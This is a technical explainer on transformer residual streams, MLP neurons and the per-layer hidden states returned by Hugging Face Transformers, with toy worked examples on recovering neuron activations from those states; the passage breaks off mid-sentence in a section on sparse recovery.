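# The residual stream and individual neurons: what a transformer's per-layer hidden states do and do not show

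## What are the residual stream, MLP neurons and attention heads?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. The output of the last layer is used to predict the next token. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. The MLP sublayer (short for "multilayer perceptron", and often called a feed-forward network, or FFN) processes each position separately, using a wide inner vector whose entries are the MLP neurons.

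The residual stream is the vector that belongs to a token position. Each sublayer computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream. Software for running these models can return the stream's value at every layer boundary, under the name "hidden states". These hidden states don't record which neurons fired, because the neurons are inside the MLP, in a vector of a different length, and only their combined effect reaches the stream.

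### One token through one layer

The equations below describe a decoder, the type of transformer used in the GPT and Llama families, which predicts each token from the ones before it. They follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), but add the normalisation step that the primer's equations leave out. In a "pre-normalisation" model, now the standard kind, each sublayer rescales its input before doing anything else. Other layer designs change some of these steps.

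Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer, a vector of d_model numbers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of those numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. The Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Either way, the result, $\hat{x}_i$, is the sublayer's input, and the stream still holds $x_i$.

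Head $h$ then computes its head output:

$$o_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h \, W_O^h W_V^h \, \hat{x}_j$$

The matrix $W_V^h$ shrinks the vector at position $j$ to a small one (commonly 64 or 128 numbers), and $W_O^h$ expands that back to d_model numbers. The attention weight $a_{ij}^h$ sets how much the head draws from position $j$. To compute it, the head forms a "query" vector from position $i$ and a "key" vector from position $j$, takes their dot product, and divides by the square root of the head's width. Softmax then turns the scores for all positions up to $i$ into positive weights that sum to one.

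Adding all the head outputs to the stream gives the mid-layer state:

$$m_i = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h$$

The MLP reads this state, not $x_i$. After a second normalisation, its input matrix $W_{in}$ widens the vector from d_model to d_mlp numbers, and a nonlinearity $\phi$ acts on each of them separately. The results are the neuron activations. An output matrix brings them back down to d_model, and the layer ends with one more addition:

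$$n_i = \phi(W_{in}\,\hat{m}_i) \qquad\qquad x_i' = m_i + W_{out}\, n_i$$

GPT-2 and other older models also add a bias vector, a fixed learned offset, in each step. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that respond to rare tokens, includes these biases in the formula. The nonlinearity in these models is typically GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

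Describing the same computation one neuron at a time is more informative. Neuron $j$ corresponds to row $j$ of $W_{in}$ and column $j$ of $W_{out}$. Its activation $n_j$ is $\phi$ applied to the dot product of its row with the normalised mid-layer state. The neuron adds $n_j$ times its column to the stream, and the MLP output is the sum of these d_mlp scaled columns. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known interpretation by Geva and colleagues (2021), in which the MLP is a key-value memory. The row is a key that detects a pattern, and the column is the value that the neuron adds when the pattern is present.

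In a toy example with two coordinates and three neurons, suppose the mid-layer state is (1, −1). Its root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm with learned weights of 1 leaves it unchanged. If the rows of $W_{in}$ are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), their dot products with the state are 2, −1 and 2. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so the neuron activations are 2, 0 and 2. If the columns of $W_{out}$ are (0.5, 1), (3, 3) and (−0.5, 0.5), the first neuron adds (1, 2) to the stream, the second adds nothing and the third adds (−1, 1). The MLP output is therefore (0, 3), and adding it to the mid-layer state gives a layer output of (1, 2). The first coordinate is unchanged because the contributions from the first and third neurons cancel.

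### The gated MLP

Many recent models, Llama among them, have an MLP with three matrices where GPT-2 has two. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), which trains a range of small Llama-type models, lists them by their usual names: gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices both widen the normalised mid-layer state to d_mlp numbers. The nonlinearity acts on the gate's result only, and the two vectors are then multiplied entry by entry:

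$$n_i = \phi(W_{gate}\,\hat{m}_i) \odot (W_{up}\,\hat{m}_i) \qquad\qquad x_i' = m_i + W_{down}\, n_i$$

In a gated MLP, a neuron is the product of a gate and a linear term, and $W_{down}$ takes the place of $W_{out}$. In the common variant, SwiGLU, the function $\phi$ is SiLU, which multiplies an input by its own sigmoid (a curve that rises from 0 to 1) and has much the same shape as GELU. A plain GELU neuron never falls below about −0.17, so "active" can only mean large and positive. A gated neuron can also be strongly negative, because its linear term can have either sign, and it then adds its column of $W_{down}$ to the stream with the sign reversed.

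Treating the product as "the neuron" is a well-founded convention, because the product is the number that multiplies a column of the output matrix. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) uses this definition, taking a neuron to be the activation before the down projection. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a method for detecting factual errors from MLP activity, instead examines the gate output and the up output separately in gated models. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts neurons in the gate and up projections too, as well as in the query, key and value vectors of the attention heads.

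### A hidden state is a running sum

Since every sublayer only adds, the layer equations unroll. Write $x^0$ for the vector that enters the first layer and $x^k$ for the hidden state after layer $k$, at one token position. Then

$$x^k = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{k} \Big( \sum_h o^{l,h} + W_{out}^l\, n^l \Big)$$

The hidden state after layer $k$ is the embedding plus every head output and every MLP output up to that point. The embedding is a learned vector looked up for the token. In GPT-2 it also includes a vector for the token's position. Llama instead encodes position in the queries and keys. Normalisation does not change the sum, because it acts only on the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads.

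GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Ignoring biases, the state after the last layer is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of 3,072 scaled columns.

Ferrando and colleagues extend the sum to the model's prediction. The model multiplies the final state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so every logit includes a separate contribution from each head and each MLP. GPT-2 and Llama models normalise the state once more before this step, so the contributions share a scale factor that depends on the whole sum.

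The parts still depend on one another. The MLP in layer 20 computes its neurons' activations from what the embedding, the first 19 layers and the attention heads in layer 20 have added to the stream. Removing one head in layer 3 therefore generally changes what every later head and MLP adds.

This view of the model comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that used it to reverse-engineer trained models. They did not claim that the mathematics was new, and traced the construction back to highway networks and LSTMs, two older designs in which information can be carried past a layer by addition. These vectors were usually called "embeddings", but they preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed that the vector at one token often holds information about other tokens, which the older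 name obscures.

The original transformer paper joins the attention heads' small result vectors end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and rewrote the product as an equivalent sum with one term for each head. Code usually uses the joined form because it runs faster on hardware, so a running model often doesn't compute each head's term separately.

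Because the residual stream is purely additive, anything added to it stays until a later sublayer adds the opposite. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports hints of such clearing in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost directly against their input weights. The paper also defines "virtual weights" as the product of a later layer's input matrix with an earlier layer's output matrix. Normalisation aside, these measure how strongly the later neurons respond to the earlier ones along the direct path between them, however many layers lie in between.

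Their well-known paper offers little on MLP neurons. The models it analyzes have at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work. The additive algebra still holds for full-sized models and has become common notation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) uses the phrase "hidden states in the residual streams", which combines the library's term, hidden states, with the researchers' term, residual stream. The indexing can confuse readers because it differs between sources. In the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, the state numbered $l$ is the output of layer $l$, whereas in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*,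 a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) with otherwise nearly identical equations, it is the input to layer $l$.

### Two models in numbers

GPT-2 small is an old model that researchers still use as a test case, and Llama 3.1 8B is a larger open model from Meta. For GPT-2, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768 for "the embeddings and hidden states". Hugging Face leaves the inner width of the MLP empty by default, which means four times the stream's width, according to Modular's *Step 01*, a tutorial on rebuilding the model. For GPT-2 small, that is 3,072. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an MLP width of 14,336 for Llama 3.1 8B. The configuration file of a compressed copy on Hugging Face has the same three values.

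| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream (d_model) | 768 | 4,096 |
| Neurons per MLP (d_mlp) | 3,072 | 14,336 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Type of MLP | plain, GELU | gated, SwiGLU |
| Neuron activations per token, all layers | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Hidden states per token | 13 | 33 |
| Numbers in those hidden states | 9,984 | 135,168 |

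The embedding counts as the first hidden state, so a model has one more hidden state than it has layers. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B computes 458,752 neuron activations, while its hidden states hold 135,168 numbers in total, fewer than a third as many.

Elhage and colleagues called the stream a bottleneck because of this imbalance. In their example, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Counted over all layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons per stream dimension, and GPT-2 small has 48. The MLPs also hold most of Llama's learned weights. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* gives the number of weights in a gated MLP as three times d_model times d_mlp. For Llama, that is about 176 million per layer and 5.6 billion over its 32 layers, out of roughly 8 billion weights in the whole model.

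### Two meanings of "neuron"

Much confusion about hidden states comes from the word "neuron", which has two established uses. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for a value that has passed through an elementwise nonlinearity, and call the entries of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". By this definition, GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, all in the MLP.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension from any component of a network. It gives the example of BERT base, an early transformer for analysing text, in which the output of one layer "has 768 neurons" and the output of one attention head has 64. The layer's 768 neurons are the coordinates of a hidden state.

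The broad use of "neuron", for any dimension of a learned vector, is the older one in language research. In the recurrent networks that came before the transformer, each coordinate of the hidden state was the output of a nonlinearity, so the broad and narrow meanings largely coincided. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), for example, uses the phrase "individual dimensions (neurons)" of a learned vector. In a transformer the two meanings differ, because a coordinate of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from every earlier sublayer and has no nonlinearity of its own.

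Both uses of "neuron" are still current. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) extracted hidden states from 104 models and described the data for Llama 2 7B as 67,000 samples by 5 layers by "4096 neurons", which is the width of the residual stream. *NeST* (2026), a method for tuning a model's safety behaviour, takes the "hidden representation" at each layer and summarises each "neuron" by the largest value of its coordinate over the prompt, which is probably the same broad use. Even Arora and colleagues, who distinguish MLP activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream, refer to a "neuron basis" for all three.

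From here on, "neuron" means an MLP neuron, which is an entry of the vector $n$ in the equations above, and "coordinate" means a single number in a hidden state. Some papers call coordinates neurons too, but you can usually tell which is meant from the number reported per layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 means coordinates, 14,336 means MLP neurons, and 28,672 would mean that gate and up outputs were counted separately.

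## What do the hidden-state tensors returned for each layer contain?

Hugging Face's Transformers library returns hidden states only if the user sets `output_hidden_states=True` in the call or in the model's configuration. The output then includes `hidden_states`, a tuple of tensors (a fixed-length, ordered list of numerical arrays). According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* manual page, the tuple has one tensor for the output of the embeddings and one for each layer. Each tensor has the shape (batch, sequence, d_model), so its three indices pick out a text, a token position and a coordinate.

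The manual's example sentence, "Hello, my dog is cute", is six tokens long for GPT-2. With GPT-2 small, the call looks like this:

```python
out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
len(out.hidden_states)       # 13
out.hidden_states[0].shape   # (1, 6, 768)
```

Python counts from zero, so the 13 tensors have the indices 0 to 12. In the notation of the running sum, where $x^k$ is the residual stream after layer $k$, they contain:

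| Entry | Content for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | $x^0$, the token vector plus the position vector |
| `hidden_states[1]` | $x^1$, the stream after the first layer |
| `hidden_states[2]` to `hidden_states[11]` | $x^2$ to $x^{11}$ |
| `hidden_states[12]` | $x^{12}$ after the model's final normalisation |

Entry 1 is the hidden state after the first layer has added its attention and MLP outputs, so it contains information from other tokens. People often mistake it for the embeddings, which are in entry 0. The code adds to the confusion by also numbering layers from zero, so the block `model.h[0]` takes entry 0 as input and produces entry 1.

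You can tell the two entries apart by comparing the same token at the same position in two different texts. Its vector in entry 0 is identical in both, while its vector in entry 1 generally changes with the words before it. The same word can be a different token, though, because GPT-2's tokenizer treats a space as part of the word that follows. "Hello" is token 15496 without a leading space and token 18435 with one, and the two have different embeddings.

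Batching texts of unequal length can cause another indexing error. The shorter texts need padding tokens, which Hugging Face advises adding on the right for GPT-2 because the model uses absolute position embeddings. The returned tensors include vectors for the padding, so selecting the last position with `[:, -1, :]` gives a padding token's state for every text except the longest.

### The last entry

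Unlike the others, the last tensor in GPT-2 and Llama is stored after the model's final normalisation, so the tuple does not contain the full running sum ($x^{12}$ in GPT-2 small).

In the 4.x versions with a hand-written loop, the code for GPT-2 and Llama stores the stream before each layer runs, normalises it when the loop ends, and then appends the result. The last entry, `hidden_states[-1]`, is therefore normalised. In its general page on model outputs, Hugging Face warns that this entry may differ from `last_hidden_state`, a separate field with the model's final output, but does not say how individual models behave. A user of version 3.1.0 asked on the library's forum, under the title *Last layer hidden state*, whether GPT-2's tensor came from before or after the final normalisation.

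Comparing the last entry with earlier ones gives misleading results. Suppose a two-coordinate model has the state (6, 2) before its last layer, and the layer adds (1, −1). The stream is now (7, 1), with a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm with learned weights of 1 turns it into (1.4, 0.2). Subtracting the last two entries of the tuple gives (−4.6, −1.8) instead of the (1, −1) that the layer added. A plot of vector length by layer would also show a sharp drop at the end, caused by RMSNorm rather than by any attention head or MLP.

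Such a jump may explain a result in a reply to *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a post on the same forum. The commenter ran a small check on the open model Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that middle-layer and final-layer states had very different scales. Final normalisation would produce this kind of gap, but the check did not rule out other causes.

Another mistake is to normalise the last entry twice. The logit lens, a common technique, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to every hidden state to see which next token each one would predict. In GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry has already been normalised. A second RMSNorm would be harmless if the learned weights were all 1, but real models have unequal weights, and the second pass multiplies by them again. If the weights in the example are 2 and 0.5, the correct final state is (2.8, 0.1), and normalising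 it again gives about (2.83, 0.025). The second coordinate is now a quarter of its correct size, which can change the order of the predicted tokens.

One can check whether the last entry already includes the final normalisation by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, without normalising first, and comparing the result with the model's logits. If the two match up to rounding error, as they should for GPT-2 and Llama, the entry is already normalised. Recovering $x^{12}$ from it then requires further information, because RMSNorm discards the vector's scale and layer normalisation discards both its scale and its mean.

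### Changes to the library in 2025 and 2026

This check is worth running on any installed version because Hugging Face has rewritten the code that collects hidden states. Each model's main function used to build the tuple itself, one layer at a time. In July 2025, version 4.54.0 cut the Llama model files to about 500 lines, keeping the core of the model and hiding the library's general features (Hugging Face, *release notes*, 2025). Version 5.0.0, the first major release in five years, followed in January 2026 (Hugging Face, *release notes*, 2026).

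The newer method uses forward hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model produces its output. According to Hugging Face's *model output tracing*, each model has a table that maps output fields to component classes, such as `hidden_states` to the decoder block. A wrapper named `capture_outputs` attaches a hook to every component of that class and adds the outputs to the returned object. The wrapper got its present form in version 5.2.0, when the developers split an older one, `check_model_inputs`, in two (Hugging Face, *New Model additions*).

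Hooks on the outputs of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks would give only 12 tensors, without the embeddings or the final normalisation. To preserve the old format, the 5.x code appears by default to add the first block's input (the embeddings) at the start and replace the last block's output with `last_hidden_state`. The documentation doesn't mention this step, so the comparison with the logits is safer than relying on the description.

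The redesign has two practical consequences. In version 5.17.0, GPT-2's main function no longer lists `output_hidden_states` among its named arguments and instead accepts it through a mechanism that takes any extra keyword. A misspelled keyword may therefore leave the field empty without causing an error. The hooks also depend on exact classes, so they can miss a layer that a user has replaced with a custom version unless the table is up to date. Hugging Face updates the table automatically for models loaded with `from_pretrained`, the usual loading function, but a user who builds a model directly has to call the update function.

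Models from outside the library may not follow this format. Some custom models save memory by putting only the final hidden state, a single tensor, in the `hidden_states` field, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.training.model_output_utils*, a page from the manual for its training software. `hidden_states[-1]` still runs on such an output, but it selects the last text in the batch instead of the last layer. At two bytes per number, the full set of hidden states for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 270 kilobytes of memory per token, or 270 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens.

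### What the tuple leaves out

The library returns the stream only after both the attention sublayer and the MLP have added to it. Subtracting each entry from the next gives the sum of the two additions (except at the last layer, for the reason above), but not how much came from each.

The toy layer used earlier to explain the MLP had a mid-layer state of (1, −1) and an MLP output of (0, 3), which gave a final state of (1, 2). Suppose the stream entered that layer as (0, −1), so that attention added (1, 0). The returned tensors contain (0, −1) and (1, 2), which differ by (1, 3). These tensors would contain the same values if attention had added (1, 3) and the MLP had added nothing.

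The table gives the size of each quantity for one token in one layer, and the option that returns it.

| Quantity | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 768 | 4,096 | `output_hidden_states` |
| Mid-layer state | 768 | 4,096 | none |
| Attention output, all heads together | 768 | 4,096 | none |
| MLP output | 768 | 4,096 | none |
| Separate head outputs | 9,216 | 131,072 | none |
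| Neuron activations | 3,072 | 14,336 | none |

The mid-layer state is the most useful of the missing vectors for its size. Subtracting the layer's input from it gives the attention output, and subtracting it from the layer's output gives the MLP output. Whether the neuron activations can then be recomputed from the model's weights is a separate question. Users can also record the missing quantities by adding their own hooks, which the library's capture system supports. For example, Hugging Face's *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* registers an extra recorder to capture which of several alternative MLPs a model uses.

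### What `output_attentions` adds

A second option, `output_attentions=True`, returns the attention weights as one tensor per layer, of shape (batch, heads, sequence, sequence). For the six-token example, GPT-2 small returns 12 tensors of shape (1, 12, 6, 6). The embeddings have no entry, so `attentions[0]` comes from the layer that turns `hidden_states[0]` into `hidden_states[1]`. In each head's 6-by-6 matrix, row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ assigns to each token, with zeros for later tokens.

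The option returns the attention weights but not the head outputs, which also depend on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. An older version of Hugging Face's GPT-2 code multiplies these weights by the value vectors (the small vectors that $W_V$ produces) and passes the result through the model, but appends only the weights to the optional output.

A token with a large attention weight can contribute little to a head's output. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and that $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the two tokens' states into (0.1, 0) and (5, −5). The first token contributes (0.09, 0) to the output and the second contributes (0.5, −0.5). The second contribution is larger, even though the attention weights alone would make that token look almost irrelevant.

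The library returns the value vectors elsewhere, in the `past_key_values` field, a cache that stores each layer's keys and values so that the model does not have to recompute them for the next token. Hugging Face confusingly describes the cache's contents as "pre-computed hidden-states", but keys and values are projections made inside the attention sublayer, not states of the residual stream. A user could compute the head outputs from the attention weights, the cached values and the model's $W_O$ matrix, but the library does not do this multiplication.

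Attention weights also take a lot of memory to store, because their number grows with the square of the text's length. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head produces a million weights for a 1,000-token text. Storing them all at two bytes per weight takes about 2 gigabytes. Fast attention routines avoid storing these weights, so users usually have to load the model with the slower "eager" routine to get them.

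### Hidden states during generation

All of this applies to a single pass over a finished text. When the library's `generate()` function produces new text, it runs the model once for each new token. To get the hidden states, the user has to set both `return_dict_in_generate=True` and `output_hidden_states=True`. The `hidden_states` field is then a tuple of steps, and each step is a tuple of layers like the one above. This makes `hidden_states[-1]` the last step, while `hidden_states[0][-1]` is the last layer of the first step.

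The steps also differ in length. At step 0 the model processes the whole prompt. From then on it takes the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache and processes only the newest token, so it doesn't compute or return their hidden states again. If GPT-2 small continues the six-token prompt with four new tokens, the steps are:

| Step | Tokens processed | Shape of each layer's tensor | Token chosen |
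|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the six prompt tokens | (1, 6, 768) | new token 1 |
| 1 | new token 1 | (1, 1, 768) | new token 2 |
| 2 | new token 2 | (1, 1, 768) | new token 3 |
| 3 | new token 3 | (1, 1, 768) | new token 4 |

Joining the hidden states from each generation step along the sequence axis gives nine positions for a ten-token text. The fourth new token has no hidden state because generation stopped before the model processed it. Running the model again on the completed text gives the missing state and, up to rounding, the same values at the other nine positions. With the cache off, each step returns states for the whole text so far, so the joined states repeat the earlier positions.

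The phrase "the hidden state of a generated token" can therefore mean either the state from which the model chose the token or the state at the token's own position, which the model computes one step later. In the forum reply on *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a check on Qwen2.5-0.5B found only a moderate cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) between the two. The check was informal, but a difference is expected because the two states belong to neighbouring positions and are used to predict different tokens.

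## Can neuron activations be worked out from the hidden states?

Someone who has a text's hidden states and the model's weights can calculate the neuron activations in a layer by running the layer again on the hidden states that enter it. This gives every activation in the layer, up to rounding. Trying to infer the activations from the change between two consecutive hidden states generally fails, because many different sets of activations produce the same change.

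### Working backwards from the change

The change in the hidden state across a layer is the attention output plus the MLP output, and the hidden states before and after the layer don't show how much of the change came from each.

Even knowing the MLP output separately would not be enough to determine the neuron activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the MLP output's 4,096 coordinates is a weighted sum of the 14,336 neuron activations, with weights from one row of $W_{down}$. This gives 4,096 equations for 14,336 unknowns, so the activation vector can move in at least 10,240 independent directions without changing the MLP output. GPT-2 small has 768 equations for 3,072 unknowns, which leaves at least 2,304 such directions. These figures are minimums because they assume that no equation can be derived from the others.

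Collecting hidden states from more tokens or layers doesn't help, because each one adds 14,336 unknown activations along with its 4,096 equations.

A toy layer small enough to check by hand shows both problems. Its stream has two coordinates, and it has no normalisation. Its three ReLU neurons have the input rows (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Here are three different histories for one token:

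| | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Attention adds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Mid-layer state | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Neuron activations | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| MLP adds | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Stream leaving the layer | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total change | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

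The stream changes by (1, 1) in all three histories. In history A the first two neurons are active, and in history B only the third is. In history C no neuron is active, and attention makes the whole change.

Knowing that the MLP added (1, 1) would rule out history C but not decide between A and B. The third neuron's column is the sum of the other two, so lowering the first two activations by $t$ and raising the third by $t$ doesn't change the output. Every activation vector of the form $(1-t,\ 1-t,\ t)$ therefore produces (1, 1). ReLU activations can't be negative, so $t$ must lie between 0 and 1, but this still leaves infinitely many candidates, including (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

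This count treats the activations as free numbers, although they all come from a single mid-layer state with only d_model coordinates. Someone with the MLP's weights could therefore look for a mid-layer state $m$ that satisfies

$$m + \mathrm{MLP}(m) = x'$$

where $x'$ is the hidden state after the layer. There are now as many equations as unknowns, and they use the final state itself, which the change alone doesn't reveal. In the toy layer this works: the only mid-layer state that leads to (2, 3) is (1, 2), so the activations must be (1, 1, 0).

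Other layers can have several solutions. Suppose the stream is a single number, and one ReLU neuron reads it with weight 1 and writes with weight −2. If the mid-layer state is 1, the neuron activates and adds −2, giving −1. If the mid-layer state is −1, the neuron stays at zero and the result is also −1. Neurons that write against the direction they read cause this ambiguity, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such neurons in trained models. The equation is also nonlinear, so a program would have to search for a solution, and it would be hard to check whether that solution was the only one.

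### Working forwards from the layer's input

The forward route repeats the layer's calculation, so there is no equation to solve. Attention runs first, on the hidden states at the chosen position and all earlier ones, and gives the mid-layer state. The first half of the MLP then turns that state into the neuron activations.

To run this on the toy layer, it needs an attention head. Let the token be the second of two, and let the head's query and key matrices be zero. Every attention score is then zero, and softmax gives each position a weight of 0.5. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged, the head simply adds the average of the two positions' states. The three histories then differ only in the states entering the layer:

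| | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token's state | (−1, −2) | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Second token's state | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Average, added by attention | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Mid-layer state of the second token | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Neuron activations | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The same weights give the right activations each time, although the change in the second token's state is identical in all three histories.

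Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested part of this procedure on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They ran each model normally and saved its keys and values, along with the residual stream entering each layer. Then they recomputed the keys and values from the stream. In the five models with ordinary attention, every recomputed number matched the saved one exactly, in all layers.

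In their sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, the recomputed values matched in all 34 layers, but the keys did not match in the 29 layers where attention covers only a limited window of recent tokens. Qasim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how these layers number positions within the window. Whatever the cause, a rerun has to use the same weights, position numbers and attention limits as the original run.

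The comparison covered keys and values, which the model computes before the neurons. A second test from the same preprint also included the MLPs. Qasim and colleagues ran a small model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?", replaced the second run's residual stream at one layer with the first run's, and let it continue. The output was "Canberra", and the next-token probabilities were identical to those of the first run. This held at every layer of the two models they tried. The result is unsurprising, since both runs do the same arithmetic from that layer on, but the test would have failed if the model had stored relevant information anywhere else.

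Engineers already compute neuron activations from saved hidden states when they train large models. The gradient of an MLP's output matrix depends on these activations, but storing them for every layer takes a lot of memory. One common solution is to save checkpoints between layers and run the forward pass again to recover everything else, which doubles the time spent on the forward pass. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) calls this "full recomputation". If the recomputed activations were wrong, the gradients would be too.

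Llama's hidden states can determine more than three times as many neuron activations because the activations contain no independent information. Both are computed from the text and the weights. A single layer's hidden states are enough to compute the activations in all later layers if they cover every position. Given `hidden_states[10]`, one can run the eleventh layer, use its output to run the twelfth, and continue to the end. The first ten layers' activations cannot be computed this way unless one can first recover the input text from the hidden state.

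The normalisation of the tuple's last entry doesn't affect calculating neuron activations, because the last layer's neurons depend on the entry before it, which the library returns unnormalised.

Rounding can make recomputed activations differ slightly from the originals. Qasim and colleagues got exact matches because they repeated the same operations in the same order. A different attention routine, batch size or number format can change the last digits, and so can saving the hidden states at lower precision. This is harmless for most neurons, but a ReLU neuron whose input is very close to zero may be slightly positive in one run and exactly zero in the other.

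### What the forward route needs

Researchers often save only the last token's hidden states, but rerunning the layer also requires the states at all earlier positions, because attention can draw on any of them. In history A of the toy example, the second token enters the layer with state (1, 2), and its neuron activations are (1, 1, 0). If the first token's state changes from (−1, −2) to (3, −2) and the second token's stays the same, the head adds (2, 0), the second token's mid-layer state becomes (3, 2), and its neuron activations become (3, 0, 1). The first token in a text is the exception, because it has no earlier positions.

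Without the model's weights, even the hidden states of every text ever written would not determine the neuron activations. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doubles its activation but leaves its contribution to the stream unchanged, so every hidden state in the model stays the same. In the toy layer, the first neuron has an activation of 1 in history A, but it would have an activation of 2 if its input weights were (2, 0) and its output weights were (0.5, 0). Reordering the neurons also leaves the stream unchanged, so "neuron 7" has no meaning apart from a particular set of weights.

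In a gated model, multiplying a neuron's row of $W_{up}$ and its column of $W_{down}$ by −1 reverses the sign of its activation without changing the model's output. Whether the neuron is "strongly positive" or "strongly negative" on some text therefore depends partly on chance in training, and the sign is meaningful only together with the neuron's column of $W_{down}$.

Skipping attention and feeding the hidden state straight into the MLP gives the wrong activations. The code still runs without an error, because the hidden state has the same length as the mid-layer state the MLP should receive. In the example with the first token at (3, −2), this shortcut gives (1, 1, 0) instead of (3, 0, 1), so the second neuron looks active when it is not.

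Ignoring normalisation, the error in each neuron's input is the dot product of its row with the attention output. The error is therefore largest for neurons that respond to what attention has just brought in from other tokens. These are often the neurons a researcher wants to study, for example to learn how a model uses context. In history C the shortcut happens to give the right answer, (0, 0, 0), so spot checks on a few tokens can miss the mistake.

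Published equations can also lead to this error. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, writes each layer with the MLP before attention. That order is fine for the note's argument, but attention comes first in GPT-2 and Llama, so code that copied the equations would feed the MLP the wrong state.

The stream is a sum, but later layers do not respond to its parts separately, because of the nonlinearity and the normalisation. The toy neurons have activations (1, 1, 0) on the state (1, 2) and (0, 0, 1) on the state (0, −1). On the sum of the two states, (1, 1), their activations are (1, 0, 0), not the sum of the separate activations, (1, 1, 1). The MLP therefore has to process the whole mid-layer state at once to give the neuron activations, and running it on the embedding and each earlier output separately and adding up the results does not work.

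### Could sparse activations rescue the backward route?

Having fewer equations than unknowns rules out a unique solution only if the activations can take any values. If most neurons are at zero for a given token, one can look for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries, and mathematicians have worked out when this succeeds.

*On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) includes a basic result about sparse solutions. If a system has $n$ equations and any $n$ columns of its matrix are linearly independent, then a solution with at most $n/2$ nonzero entries is the unique sparsest solution. For the MLP output of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit would be 2,048 active neurons out of 14,336, or 14%.

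The toy layer has two equations, so the method can reliably recover at most one active neuron. The sparsest way to produce (1, 1) is (0, 0, 1), which is correct for history B. In history A two neurons were active, so the method returns the wrong answer, with no sign of the error.

Finding the sparsest solution by trying out combinations is hopeless at this scale. A practical alternative is to choose the solution whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. Donoho and Tanner (2006), in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*, calculated how sparse a vector must be for this to give the right answer. Their limits depend on the number of equations per unknown. One of the values they list is 0.25, which is exactly the ratio in GPT-2 small. For an MLP of that size, the limits come to about:

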